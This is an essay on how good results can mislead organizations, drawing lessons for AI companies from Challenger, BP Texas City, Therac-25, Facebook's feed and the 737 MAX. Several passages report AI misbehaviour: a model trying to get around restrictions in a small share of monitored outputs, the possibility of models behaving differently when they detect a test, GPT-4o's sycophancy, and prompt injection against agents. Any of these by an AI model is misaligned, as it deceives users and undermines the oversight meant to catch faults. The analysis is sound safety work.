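The contrast between surgeons and bankers suggests that success misleads people most when they can't easily tell whether they have met their goal. The risk also rises when conditions have changed since the earlier successes, or when luck prevented a disaster and nobody recorded how close it came. People can learn a good deal from success when results are quick, clear and closely tied to the goal. AI companies are more like the surgeons when they fix faults that customers notice, but trying to make a model behave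 well where nobody checks is closer to the bankers' situation.

Conditions also change faster in AI than they did in most of these industries. Audia and colleagues studied a single, clearly announced legal change, and they were unsure whether their findings applied to high-technology industries, where change is continuous and often unexpected. An AI company that revises its methods every few months may be less likely to cling to an old strategy than an airline was in 1978, but it can keep revising its training without questioning its belief that user ratings are a good guide.

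It is also less certain that companies will learn from their failures in AI. Schulze, Barlow and Angus point out in *Learning from Failed Innovation Experiments* that the evidence for learning from failure comes from settings where failures are rare and their causes are fairly clear. They consider it uncertain whether organizations learn from failed experiments when failures are common and their causes are hard to identify. Research on new ways of training AI models is often like this, because developers change many things at once.

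No comparable study of AI companies appears to exist, and one would be difficult to do. Only a few companies build the most capable models, far fewer than the 29 banks in Zollo's analysis. A researcher could compare releases instead of companies, but five companies with ten releases each would not provide 50 independent cases, because each company's models share staff, data and methods.

The researcher would also need to know how confident each company was in its alignment method before a release and how the next model behaved. Companies rarely publish how confident they were, and outsiders would have to measure the model's behavior without relying on the tests that had made the company confident.

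## How have other industries misread good results?

Studies of many firms can show whether success tends to mislead people, but they rarely show what managers were looking at when they went wrong. Official inquiries and leaked documents sometimes do. In each of the four cases below, the good result was real. Shuttles came back safely, injury rates fell, radiation machines treated patients without accidents, and people interacted more with a news feed. These cases are famous because they ended badly, so they show how such mistakes happen but not how often.

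### Space Shuttle *Challenger*

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven crew members. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint between the segments of its two solid-fuel boosters. The Rogers Commission, the presidential commission that investigated the accident, found that the seals in one joint of the right booster had failed and let hot gas escape.

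The designers of the space shuttle's boosters had not expected hot gas to touch the O-rings that sealed the joints. But in a 1977 test the joint opened under pressure instead of closing, which could leave the rings too loose to seal. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called the design unacceptable. The manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, did not think the test showed a serious problem, and NASA kept the basic design.

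On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a booster O-ring by 0.053 inches, and the shuttle landed safely. After more erosion in February 1984, Thiokol, the booster's manufacturer, calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches. A laboratory test had shown that a ring could still seal with 0.095 inches missing, so NASA kept flying with a margin of about 5 percent. Later tests showed that a ring could seal with 0.125 inches missing. By then, NASA and Thiokol were debating how much erosion was acceptable, even though the rings were not supposed to erode at all.

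Erosion soon exceeded the calculated maximum. On a flight in April 1985, a ring at one booster's nozzle eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed, leaving only the backup ring to hold. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, placed a formal constraint on launches and then waived it for every later flight. In December, Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem in its tracking system while its engineers were still looking for a solution. Thiokol's Brian Russell told the Rogers Commission that he had proposed this at NASA's request.

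Several engineers objected. Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol wrote to his vice president in July 1985 that a similar failure in a joint between segments could cost lives. Another Thiokol engineer, Robert Ebeling, told colleagues that the company should ship no more motors until it had fixed the seals. The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F, the coldest joint temperature on any earlier flight, but their managers overruled them.

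In the discussions that night, managers looked at the temperatures of the flights with damaged rings, which ranged from 53 to 75°F and showed no clear pattern. When the Rogers Commission later added the flights without damage, a clear pattern appeared. The first row below gives the Commission's count of flights with heat damage in the joints between segments. The second gives the same count for a smaller group of flights, calculated here from the Commission's flight records.

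| Flights before *Challenger*'s last | Damage at 63°F or below | Damage at 66°F or above |
|---|---|---|
| All 24 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 20 |
| The 15 with the highest leak-test pressure | 4 of 4 | 2 of 11 |

If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is

(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) = 0.0033

or about 1 in 300.

The second row matters because NASA had also raised the air pressure it used to check the joints for leaks. The higher pressure could blow holes in a protective putty and give hot gas a path to the rings. At the nozzle joints, damage rose from 12 percent of flights at the lowest test pressure to 88 percent at the highest. NASA and Thiokol knew this but kept the higher pressure because it gave them more confidence that the first ring would seal. All four cold flights came after the change, so the pressure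 might have caused their damage. But even among the 15 flights at the highest pressure, the pattern in the table would arise by chance only about 1 time in 90. For *Challenger*'s last flight, the Commission lists a joint temperature of 31°F.

### What 24 safe flights could show

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA's management put it at 1 in 100,000. Management's figure would mean that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expect to lose only one. Estimates of the chance of main engine failure were 1 in 300 among Marshall's engineers, 1 in 10,000 at the manufacturer, and 1 in 100,000 among NASA's managers.

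The flight record could hardly settle the dispute. By the rule of three, 24 safe flights ruled out only a loss rate above about one in eight. A run of 24 safe flights would happen 79 percent of the time if the engineers were right (0.99²⁴), and almost always if the managers were right. Someone who first thought the two estimates equally likely should therefore have ended up only 56 percent confident in the managers' figure.

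The damaged O-rings were much better evidence of the space shuttle's risk than its safe returns were. Feynman argued that a dangerous vehicle would show troubles and near failures within a reasonable number of flights, as the shuttle had. But officials treated each safe return as a reason to accept the same damage again. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

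The size of the damage also reassured officials. On one flight, gas had eroded a ring by a third of its radius, and an experiment had shown that a ring did not fail until the cut was one radius deep. They called this a safety factor of three. Engineers use that term for a bridge that can carry three times its expected load without damage. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the design has failed, even though the bridge is still standing. Since nobody understood why the erosion varied from flight to flight, nobody could rule out three times as much erosion on the next flight.

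Feynman found similar reasoning about the main engines, whose turbine blades sometimes cracked. Aviation regulators counted a crack as a failure, but NASA came to count only a blade that broke completely. By that definition, no engine had failed. The new rule might have been safe, since inspectors could replace cracked blades between flights, but it depended on cracks always growing too slowly to break a blade before the next inspection.

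### Why people at NASA accepted the damage

The sociologist Diane Vaughan found in the National Archives that NASA had consistently followed its own procedures, although she had expected to find that its managers had knowingly broken the rules, as Hond (2025) reports in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. Engineers could not observe the shuttle's O-rings in flight, so they examined them afterward, worked out what had gone wrong, tried a repair and saw the next shuttle come back. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a warning sign as normal because nothing bad has followed from it.

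The Rogers Commission put more weight on poor communication. It found that the people who made the final decision didn't know the recent history of the rings or that Thiokol's engineers still opposed the launch. It thought they would probably have waited if they had known. Both explanations fit part of the evidence. Senior officials were poorly informed, but Mulloy already knew about the damage and had approved one flight after another, so better reporting would have helped him less.

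In 2003, NASA lost the shuttle *Columbia* and its crew of seven after a piece of insulating foam struck the wing during launch. Vaughan served on the board that investigated. Hond writes that the board's report echoed the findings about *Challenger*, which suggests that an organization can study this mistake in detail and still repeat it.

In a December 2025 essay, the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI agents. The essay, which Willison (2025) quotes in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, argues that companies are letting unreliable models take consequential actions. One danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or other text the agent will read. Because most tasks go well, companies relax their precautions or stop having people check what the agent does. Rehberger thinks they "confuse the absence of a successful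 attack with the presence of robust security."

His reasoning, though limited, is sound, since a system can go without a successful attack simply because nobody has seriously tried. It may also apply more strongly to AI agents than to rockets, because attackers have more reason to try once agents control money and confidential files, whereas a shuttle's valuable cargo doesn't make cold weather more likely.

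The passage Willison quotes doesn't measure how far companies have relaxed their checks or how often attacks succeed. Willison remarked on the lack of headline-grabbing cases of prompt injection causing real economic harm. That could mean companies have been lucky, as Rehberger fears, or that the risk is smaller than he thinks. A company that reduces human review after testing how well its agent resists attacks is also in a different position from one that does so because nothing has gone wrong yet.

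### Texas City

On March 23, 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. The contractors who died had been working in and around trailers near the unit that exploded. Some workers had just come back from a lunch celebrating an excellent injury record, according to Insurance Journal (2012).

The record was real, but it measured personal safety, which covers accidents such as falls, cuts and vehicle crashes that usually hurt one person at a time. Refineries also have to prevent leaks, fires and explosions, and engineers call this process safety. These accidents are much rarer, can kill many people at once, and have different causes, such as corroded pipes and broken instruments.

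BP judged safety mainly by the number of recordable injuries per 100 full-time workers per year, which counted a death the same as any other injury. Suppose a refinery has 60 injuries in a year, 58 from falls and similar accidents and two from leaks. The next year, injuries from falls and similar accidents halve to 29, while injuries from leaks triple to six. The total falls 42 percent, to 35, even though a disaster has become more likely.

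In July 2004, managers of BP's Texas City refinery told a senior BP executive that they had achieved their "best ever" injury rate, according to the *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) by the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents. But the report also shows that incidents in which the refinery lost containment of a material had risen from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. BP tracked these incidents but did not use the count to manage the refinery. Over the same period, the share of process safety tasks completed on time fell from 95 to 79 percent. The manager responsible for process safety said that this share had been falling since BP removed it from its bonus formula in 2003.

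Many people at the refinery knew it was dangerous. Consultants who surveyed 1,080 employees in late 2004 found an exceptional fear of catastrophic accidents and had never seen such intense worry among the people closest to the equipment. Workers thought managers paid too much attention to seat belts and too little to the risk of a disaster. According to its own business plan for 2005, the refinery would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months.

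The head of the refinery accepted the consultants' findings. On March 17, six days before the explosion, he summarized the findings for his supervisors. He also told them that 2005 might be the refinery's best year ever for safety and that it had just earned more than $1 billion, its highest profit. BP's executives had considered intervening further at Texas City, but a vice president told the CSB that they held back because injury rates had improved.

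An instrument failed in a similar way on the day of the explosion. While restarting a unit, operators pumped flammable liquid into a tower 170 feet tall, but the gauge measured the level only within the bottom nine feet. Shortly before the explosion, the control system showed 7.9 feet of liquid when there were 158. The tower overflowed, and the liquid escaped through an old vent stack, forming a cloud that ignited.

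Earlier startups had shown warning signs. In more than three-quarters of startups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the range of the gauge. The CSB also counted eight earlier incidents involving the vent system, but the refinery had investigated only two of them as safety problems. Each time, the unit started up or the vapor blew away without a disaster.

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), chaired by former Secretary of State James Baker, concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for acceptable process safety. The panel found complacency about serious process risks at all five of BP's American refineries. It also warned that time without an accident doesn't necessarily mean a refinery is safe, and may make people complacent.

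The CSB found that cost-cutting and pressure to produce had damaged safety at Texas City. The Baker Panel, which was not asked to investigate the causes of the explosion, lacked the information to say whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety projects to save costs. The role of money matters because managers who cut maintenance while reading warnings about it have done more than misread an indicator. Injury rates probably made the cuts easier to defend, but better indicators alone might not have stopped them.

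In 2010, an explosion on the *Deepwater Horizon* rig killed 11 workers at a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico. Company officials had flown out that day, partly to congratulate the crew on having no injuries that caused anyone to miss work. Insurance Journal reported that a Chemical Safety Board investigator saw an "eerie resemblance" to the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery.

### Therac-25

Nancy Leveson, an engineer on the Baker Panel, had already studied another misleading safety record. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer patients with radiation, gave six people massive overdoses between mid-1985 and early 1987, and some of them died. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) traced how this happened.

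The Therac-25 could treat patients directly with a weak beam of electrons, or produce X-rays by aiming a much stronger beam at a metal target. It had to keep the strong beam from reaching a patient without the target in place. The earlier Therac-20 did this partly with hardware interlocks, physical devices that block the beam if the settings don't match. The Therac-25 relied much more on software, and its manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), reused some programs from earlier machines.

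AECL left programming errors out of its safety analysis of the Therac-25, reasoning that extensive testing, including on treatment machines already in the field, had reduced them. But the Therac-20 contained the same error that later led to deaths in Tyler, Texas. If an operator chose X-rays by mistake and quickly changed the entry to electrons, the software could miss part of the correction. The Therac-20's interlocks limited the consequences.

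A simple calculation shows why the old record was so misleading. If f is the rate at which the software makes a dangerous error and m is the share of those errors that the interlock misses, the rate of accidents is

f × m

Suppose the software makes such an error once in 1,000 treatments and the interlock misses one error in 1,000. Only one treatment in a million will harm someone, so 10,000 treatments will almost certainly pass without an accident. Without the interlock, the same software would cause about ten accidents in 10,000 treatments. The clean record is good evidence about the software and interlock together, but almost none about the software alone.

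At a teaching center in Chicago, the Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped circuit breakers whenever a new group of students started using it. Staff saw this as a nuisance rather than a warning until a physicist there heard about the Tyler accidents and investigated. He found that new students edited the settings in unusual ways, and that some of these edits set off the same software error. Each blown fuse could have been an overdose on a machine without the interlocks.

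AECL was slow to accept that the Therac-25 was at fault. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, the company could not reproduce the problem but suspected a switch. It changed the design and claimed the change made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. That December, a modified machine in Yakima, Washington, injured another patient. AECL told the hospital that the machine could not have caused the injury and that it knew of no similar cases.

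After the second overdose in Tyler, the hospital's physicist and the machine's operator worked out how to reproduce the error, which AECL's engineers had failed to do. Leveson and Turner credit users with finding the problems and forcing the company to respond. The last known overdose, in January 1987, came from a different programming error, so correcting the first one had not made the machine safe.

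Leveson noted in *Medical Devices* that no official body ever investigated the Therac-25 accidents, so outsiders know only part of how AECL developed and tested the software. The machine treated many other patients without a known overdose, so a hospital could use it for months and reasonably believe it was safe.

### Facebook's news feed

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its news feed would prioritize what it called meaningful social interactions. The company had noticed that people were posting and commenting less. It also cited research suggesting that people benefit more from talking with friends than from passively watching videos. Its new formula predicted how people would respond to each post and gave points for their responses. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of the Wall Street Journal reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*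 (2021) that a like earned one point, a reaction such as a heart or an angry face earned five, and a substantial comment could earn 30.

Such a formula doesn't distinguish a friendly conversation from an argument. Suppose a photograph of a new baby gets 100 likes and two long comments, for a score of 160. A post that insults a political party gets 20 likes and ten long comments arguing about it, for a score of 320. Facebook would show the second post to more people, although perhaps few of the people arguing would call the experience meaningful.

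Facebook's own researchers soon reported internally that false, hostile and violent content was especially common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that the new formula had pushed them toward more negative messages. These warnings reached the public mainly because Frances Haugen, a former product manager, copied thousands of pages of internal documents and gave them to the Journal and to American regulators in 2021.

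In one set of experiments, Facebook asked users whether particular posts were good or bad for the world. Users were more likely to call widely seen posts bad. The company trained a model to predict these answers and used it to show people fewer posts that users would consider bad. According to *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth*, a New York Times report by Roose, Isaac and Frenkel (2020), people saw less objectionable content but also opened Facebook less often. The company adopted a weaker version that did not reduce visits.

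Safety improvements did not always reduce use. By 2019, Facebook's data scientists had confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were unusually likely to contain misinformation or hostile content. In September 2020, the company stopped counting angry reactions when ranking posts. Merrill and Oremus of the Washington Post reported in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (2021) that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were as active as before. Facebook could apparently have made this change earlier without losing activity.

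Meta, Facebook's parent company, rejects the charge that it promoted anger for profit. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg pointed out that advertisers don't want their ads next to angry content. He also said the company made the 2018 change knowing that people would spend less time on Facebook. A spokesman said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades, since long before Facebook existed.

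Later research gives Meta some support. For three months around the 2020 US election, academic researchers working with the company showed some users the newest posts first instead of the ranked feed. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) reported that these users spent less time on Facebook and saw less uncivil content, but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. The change had no detectable effect on how polarized they were. Three months may be too short to show such an effect, and the experiment could not test how the ranking had influenced what politicians and publishers wrote. The evidence that engagement ranking spread hostile posts is therefore stronger than the evidence that it divided society.

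Facebook may have made an honest mistake in 2018 when it treated comments as a sign of meaningful contact. But after its own experiments, the company knew that comments didn't always indicate meaningful contact. It then made a trade-off by choosing the weaker version that kept people coming back, much as OpenAI did when it restored an earlier version of GPT-4o that its chief executive had already criticized.

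### How AI companies compare

Human review often catches an AI agent's mistakes, much as hardware interlocks caught the Therac-20's software errors. A programmer who approves each command before a coding agent runs it will stop some dangerous ones, so a good safety record depends on both the agent and the programmer. If the company then lets the agent run unattended, that record is weak evidence of how safe the agent will be. The commands the programmer refused would be better evidence, but people may treat those refusals as a routine annoyance, like the blown fuses in Chicago.

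Companies can replace the human reviewer with a second model that monitors the first. This may work well, but the two models may share weaknesses, especially if the same company trained both. In *The Therac-25*, written 30 years after the accidents, Leveson observed that software often controls the hardware backups that engineers still use. Such a backup can fail for the same kind of reason as the system it protects.

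BP's mistake is easy to repeat with AI, because companies have far more data on frequent faults such as rude replies than on rare events such as an agent damaging a customer's systems. In 2004, BP's managers also preferred to rely on people following procedures where they could, because new equipment cost more, though they acknowledged that this left less room for human error. An AI company makes a similar choice if it tells customers to check an agent's work instead of limiting what the agent can do.

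AI companies do record some warning signs. Anthropic, for example, found that Claude Opus 5 tried things such as getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored outputs. At a million outputs a day, that could mean up to 100 such events daily. Publishing the figure lets outsiders object, which few people could do about the O-rings before the accident. But NASA also measured its damaged rings carefully and still came to accept them. If the rate stays low and nothing terrible follows, an AI company's staff could likewise begin to see these events as a familiar quirk.

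Facebook is the closest comparison, since it also changed its software often and experimented on its users to decide which changes to keep. Its incentives differ somewhat from those of AI companies. Facebook sells advertising, so it usually earns more when people spend more time on the site. An AI company that charges a fixed monthly price may lose money on its heaviest users, although it still wants them to renew. A company that charges by the token earns more when people use its models more, and some of its customers are businesses that test the product before they buy.

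AI developers have important advantages over the people in these cases. NASA had only 24 flights to learn from, and each one risked the crew's lives. An AI company can run a model thousands of times in a simulated emergency and keep a complete log. When something goes wrong, the company can often repeat the request many times to see how frequently the fault occurs, whereas AECL's engineers could not reproduce theirs for months.

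Unlike an O-ring, a capable AI model might detect that a simulated emergency is a test and behave differently. AI models also change faster than the shuttle's boosters did. A fault may disappear before anyone gets used to it, but evidence that an older model was safe also goes out of date sooner.

Engineers at NASA and BP could compare what they saw with established practice. Marshall's engineers knew that the joint did not meet accepted standards for O-rings. In 2002, BP's engineers proposed connecting the Texas City vent system to a flare, which burns off escaping gas safely, but the company chose a cheaper option. AI developers have published principles and run many tests, but they have no comparably proven design for a model that behaves well in situations that nobody checks. This makes it harder for them to tell when they have drifted from safe practice and to know what to build instead.

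## How does success lock a company into a flawed design?

NASA and BP misread their results, but a company can also end up with an inferior method after reading its results correctly and choosing what works best at the time. This can happen because methods improve with practice, so a comparison between a familiar method and a new one favors the familiar one.

### A trap for a firm that measures well

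This is the competency trap that Levitt and March described. Suppose a firm can choose between two methods. Method A yields 50 on its first use and 2 more with each further use, up to 70. Method B yields only 40 at first but gains 5 with each further use, up to 100.

| Number of the use | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 50 | 52 | 54 | 56 | 58 | 64 | 70 | 70 |
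| Method B | 40 | 45 | 50 | 55 | 60 | 75 | 90 | 100 |

A firm that always picks whichever option currently gives better results will start with A and never try B. Each use of A improves it, while B stays at 40 because nobody practices it. After ten uses of A, the gap has grown from 10 to 30. The firm compared the two accurately each time, but it is stuck at 70 when it could have reached 100 with B.

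If the firm had started with B, its first four uses would have yielded 22 less in total than with A. B would have yielded more than A from the fifth use on, making up the loss by the eighth. The loss is much larger if the firm switches later. A firm that has already reached 70 with A would lose 105 over its first six uses of B, and would not recover that loss until the 13th. A short trial could also mislead the firm, because the first three uses of B would yield 40, 45 and 50, all well below 70.

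Levitt and March noted that firms are less likely to stay in the trap if the new method has far more potential or they can learn it quickly. If B gained 15 per use, the firm in the example would recover its losses after five uses instead of 13. But a firm that quickly settles on which method to use is more likely to stay in the trap, because dropping a method after one poor result gives it no time to improve. The trap does the most harm when newer methods are better than older ones, since a firm has usually had the most practice with the older ones.

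People in an organization can agree too early in a similar way. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, simulated an organization of 50 people who held beliefs about 30 facts. The organization taught its members a set of official beliefs and revised those beliefs by learning from members who knew more. Eventually everyone held the same beliefs, though these were not always true. The organization ended up knowing more when its members were slow to adopt the official beliefs, because it could learn only from people who still disagreed with it. If an AI company quickly persuaded every new researcher that user ratings are a good guide to a model's character, it would no longer have researchers who could correct that belief.

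### How a whole market can settle on one technology

A market can get stuck in much the same way as a firm. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, studied technologies that become more valuable as more people adopt them, which economists call increasing returns. In his example, cars have just arrived on an island and drivers may use either side of the road. Once one side has a clear lead, everyone else joins it. A minor event, such as a dog making a few early drivers swerve, might decide which side wins, so winning does not show that a side was better.

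In Arthur's main model, half the adopters prefer technology A, half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Puffert's survey of this research, *Path Dependence*, gives a numerical version. At first, people get a value of 10 from the technology they prefer and 8 from the other. Every ten adoptions of a technology raise its value by 1, so once one leads by more than 20 adoptions, everyone chooses it regardless of preference.

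Before that point, the lead changes by one with each new adopter, as if by the toss of a coin. It takes 21², or 441, adoptions on average for one technology to get 21 ahead. Both have an even chance at the start, but if A happens to lead by 10, its chance of winning is already

(10 + 21) / (21 + 21) = 0.74

or 74 percent. The winner's market share would then be real evidence that people found it useful, but very weak evidence that it was the better technology.

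Arthur also showed how a market could settle on the worse option even when everyone has the same preferences. In his example, A is worth 10 to its first adopter and gains 1 with every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. Each person sensibly chooses A. After 90 adoptions A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if the same people had adopted it.

### The objection that people can see a trap coming

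Arthur had assumed that nobody owned or promoted either technology. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis objected in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that people who expect B to become better have good reason to get it started. A company that owned B could pay the first 20 adopters in Arthur's example a total of 63 to choose it, after which B would be at least as attractive as an unused A. The company could then charge later adopters for B's advantage over A and recover its money by the 41st adopter.

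Liebowitz and Margolis also argued that people use the idea of lock-in too loosely. Some early choices have lasting effects but do no harm. Others look bad in hindsight, although nobody could have known better at the time. Liebowitz and Margolis counted the result as a market failure only when people could have recognized and achieved something better, and they doubted that this happens often.

The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard, which Levitt and March also used to illustrate competency traps. The economic historian Paul David argued that QWERTY won largely because typing schools taught touch typing on it first. Offices then bought QWERTY machines because trained typists could use them, which gave more people a reason to learn QWERTY. In his account, this kept out the Dvorak keyboard, which appeared in the 1930s and which he considered superior.

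*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse than Dvorak. Puffert agrees that the experiments showing a dramatic advantage for Dvorak were dubious. The ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cite put the advantage at no more than 2 to 6 percent, though one leading expert estimates about 10 percent. Either way, retraining typists would probably cost more than it gained. But Puffert points out that this does not refute David's account of how QWERTY became the standard.

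The claim that the VHS videotape format beat a superior rival, Betamax, is also weak, because buyers had a good reason to prefer VHS. Its tapes played for longer, and early Betamax tapes could not hold a whole American football game.

Britain's small coal wagons are a stronger example. Research cited by Puffert found that replacing them with larger, modern wagons would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 percent and returned about 24 percent a year to society. But the mines owned many of the wagons, regulations protected the owners, and the railways would have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. The small wagons survived until the government nationalized the mines and the railways after the Second World War. Another researcher had defended them as a cheap way to make small deliveries, but later evidence suggested that few customers needed small deliveries.

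The objection that people can see a trap coming is especially strong for a single firm. The firm that bears the early losses from method B also gets the later gains, so it doesn't need to persuade anyone else to switch. If its managers knew the numbers in the table, they would start with B. They fall into the trap when they can't withstand several poor results in a row, or when they don't know how good B could become, as is normal with new technology.

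### Were light-water reactors inferior?

Most nuclear power plants use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water carries heat away and slows the neutrons that sustain the reaction. Other designs used graphite with a cooling gas, or heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen. Gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate in the first years of civilian nuclear power, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*.

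In 1990, the economist Robin Cowan argued that light-water reactors had become dominant largely through circumstance. As Puffert summarizes his account, engineers adapted the design from the reactors in American nuclear submarines. During the Cold War, the United States cared more about demonstrating peaceful uses of nuclear energy quickly than about finding the most efficient design. Engineers then learned from each light-water plant, which made the same design the sensible choice for the next.

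A submarine needs a compact reactor, whereas a power company has plenty of room and cares more about the cost of electricity. A design that suited the navy might therefore have been a poor starting point for power stations, though these different needs don't prove that it was. Cowan claimed only that there were scientific and engineering reasons to believe another design might have been superior if it had received as much development.

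Other reactor designs got a serious trial. According to a history of the industry quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*, Britain and France spent 15 years trying to make gas-graphite reactors the basis of the world's nuclear programs. France sold the last one, to Spain, in 1967, and ten years later no manufacturer offered them. By the end of 1975, light-water reactors dominated the world market, and only Canada's heavy-water design remained as a potential competitor.

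This is evidence that light-water reactors were better in the conditions of the time, but it can't show which design would have been better with equal experience. Like the firm that compares a well-practiced A with an early version of B, a buyer in the 1960s was comparing a design that engineers knew well with designs they knew less well. Nobody has shown that light-water reactors were inferior, and they may have been the best design all along.

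A buyer also had little reason to find out how good a technology was. In a later model by Cowan, each trial of a technology improves it and reveals more about how good it is. The buyer pays the full cost of an unsuccessful trial, but everyone benefits from what it reveals. Liebowitz and Margolis, though generally skeptical, accepted that the model described a mistake that was avoidable in principle, because a planner who took the shared benefits into account could pay for more trials.

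### A new version of a successful plane

Boeing's 737 MAX shows how a company's successful product can shape the next one. The first 737 received its safety certificate in 1967. Over the following decades, airlines trained pilots on 737s and bought simulators and spare parts for them, so another 737 was worth more to many airlines than an equally good plane of a different type.

The Boeing 737 MAX was the 12th new version of the 737, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. In November 2011, the Indonesian airline Lion Air signed a $22 billion order for 230 planes, 201 of them MAXs, which was the largest order in Boeing's history. The MAX became the company's best-selling jet before any had crashed.

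Airlines wanted a plane that burned less fuel without requiring much new training. Boeing made it a design objective for the 737 MAX that pilots of earlier 737s would need only Level B training, which they could do without a full flight simulator. Boeing had a direct financial reason to meet this objective, because it had promised Southwest Airlines, a major 737 customer, a discount of $1 million per plane if the MAX required simulator training.

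The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which made it handle differently in some situations. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. It acted on a reading from one of the plane's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor was wrong, MCAS could force down the nose of a plane that was flying normally.

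Regulators might have demanded more training for a prominent new system. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes a plan within Boeing to downplay MCAS, and reports that references to it were removed from pilots' materials. Many pilots therefore flew the MAX without knowing MCAS existed.

On October 28, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognized the problem and told the crew to cut power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving. They landed safely. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but left out the most useful information about the near miss, which was how the crew had regained control.

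The next day, the same plane took off with a different crew. MCAS pushed its nose down more than 20 times, and the plane crashed into the sea after 13 minutes, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, another faulty sensor triggered MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX, which crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people.

### The estimate of 15 more crashes

After the Lion Air crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued an emergency order on November 7, 2018, on how pilots should respond if the plane's nose went down without their command. The FAA completed an analysis of the remaining risk on December 3, according to FlightGlobal. It estimated that if nobody corrected the flaw, a fleet of 4,800 MAXs would probably have 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years, or about one every three years, according to Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would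 have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019).

The FAA grounded the MAX only after the second crash. At a hearing in December 2019, its head, Stephen Dickson, called the estimated risk unacceptable but said the agency had already begun to act. Boeing was also working on a fix, so the FAA did not expect the flaw to remain for 45 years. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, asked why the agency had let the plane fly in the meantime. He said similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted ten or fewer fatal accidents.

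The estimate may also have been much too low. The FAA had concluded that 99 out of 100 crews could respond successfully within ten seconds, according to AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019). In a simple model, the number of crashes is

number of MCAS faults × share of crews that fail to respond in time

If one crew in ten failed instead of one in 100, 15 crashes would become 150. The agency already had some reason to doubt its figure. On the two Lion Air flights in which MCAS had malfunctioned, one crew had crashed and the other had needed help from a third pilot. If only one crew in 100 fails, the chance that at least one of two crews crashes is

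1 − 0.99² = 0.02

or 2 percent. Two flights are a small sample, and crews might have dealt with other faults that nobody reported. Even so, they were a warning that real crews might do worse than the FAA assumed.

In 2022, a National Academies expert panel recommended 13 changes to how the FAA assesses such risks, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. The FAA had declined to discuss its MAX analysis with the panel.

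### What the success of the 737 explains

Demand for a familiar plane helps explain why Boeing updated the 737 instead of designing a replacement, and why it wanted to minimize training, but it does not explain every mistake. Boeing could have kept the 737 and designed MCAS to compare both sensors, as it did after the crashes. An earlier version of MCAS on a military tanker had used more than one sensor. Relying on one sensor was an avoidable error by Liebowitz and Margolis's standard, since Boeing knew of a safer arrangement.

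Extending a proven design can also be the safer choice. Engineers know its weaknesses, and pilots make fewer mistakes in a familiar cockpit. An entirely new plane might have brought new faults. But similarity to earlier 737s had become a selling point for Boeing, which was dangerous because it gave the company a financial reason to describe a change as small when it was not.

The committee blamed faulty technical assumptions, a lack of openness by Boeing's managers and poor oversight by the FAA. It also discussed allegations of bad maintenance at both airlines and a faulty repair record for the sensor on the Lion Air plane. Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification had followed the rules, which the committee took as evidence that the rules needed to change.

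### Users who wanted the old model back

AI companies also have customers who are attached to a familiar product. When OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. OpenAI had already withdrawn that model's April update for sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that many users protested, and that some told OpenAI the new model was colder and they felt they had lost a friend.

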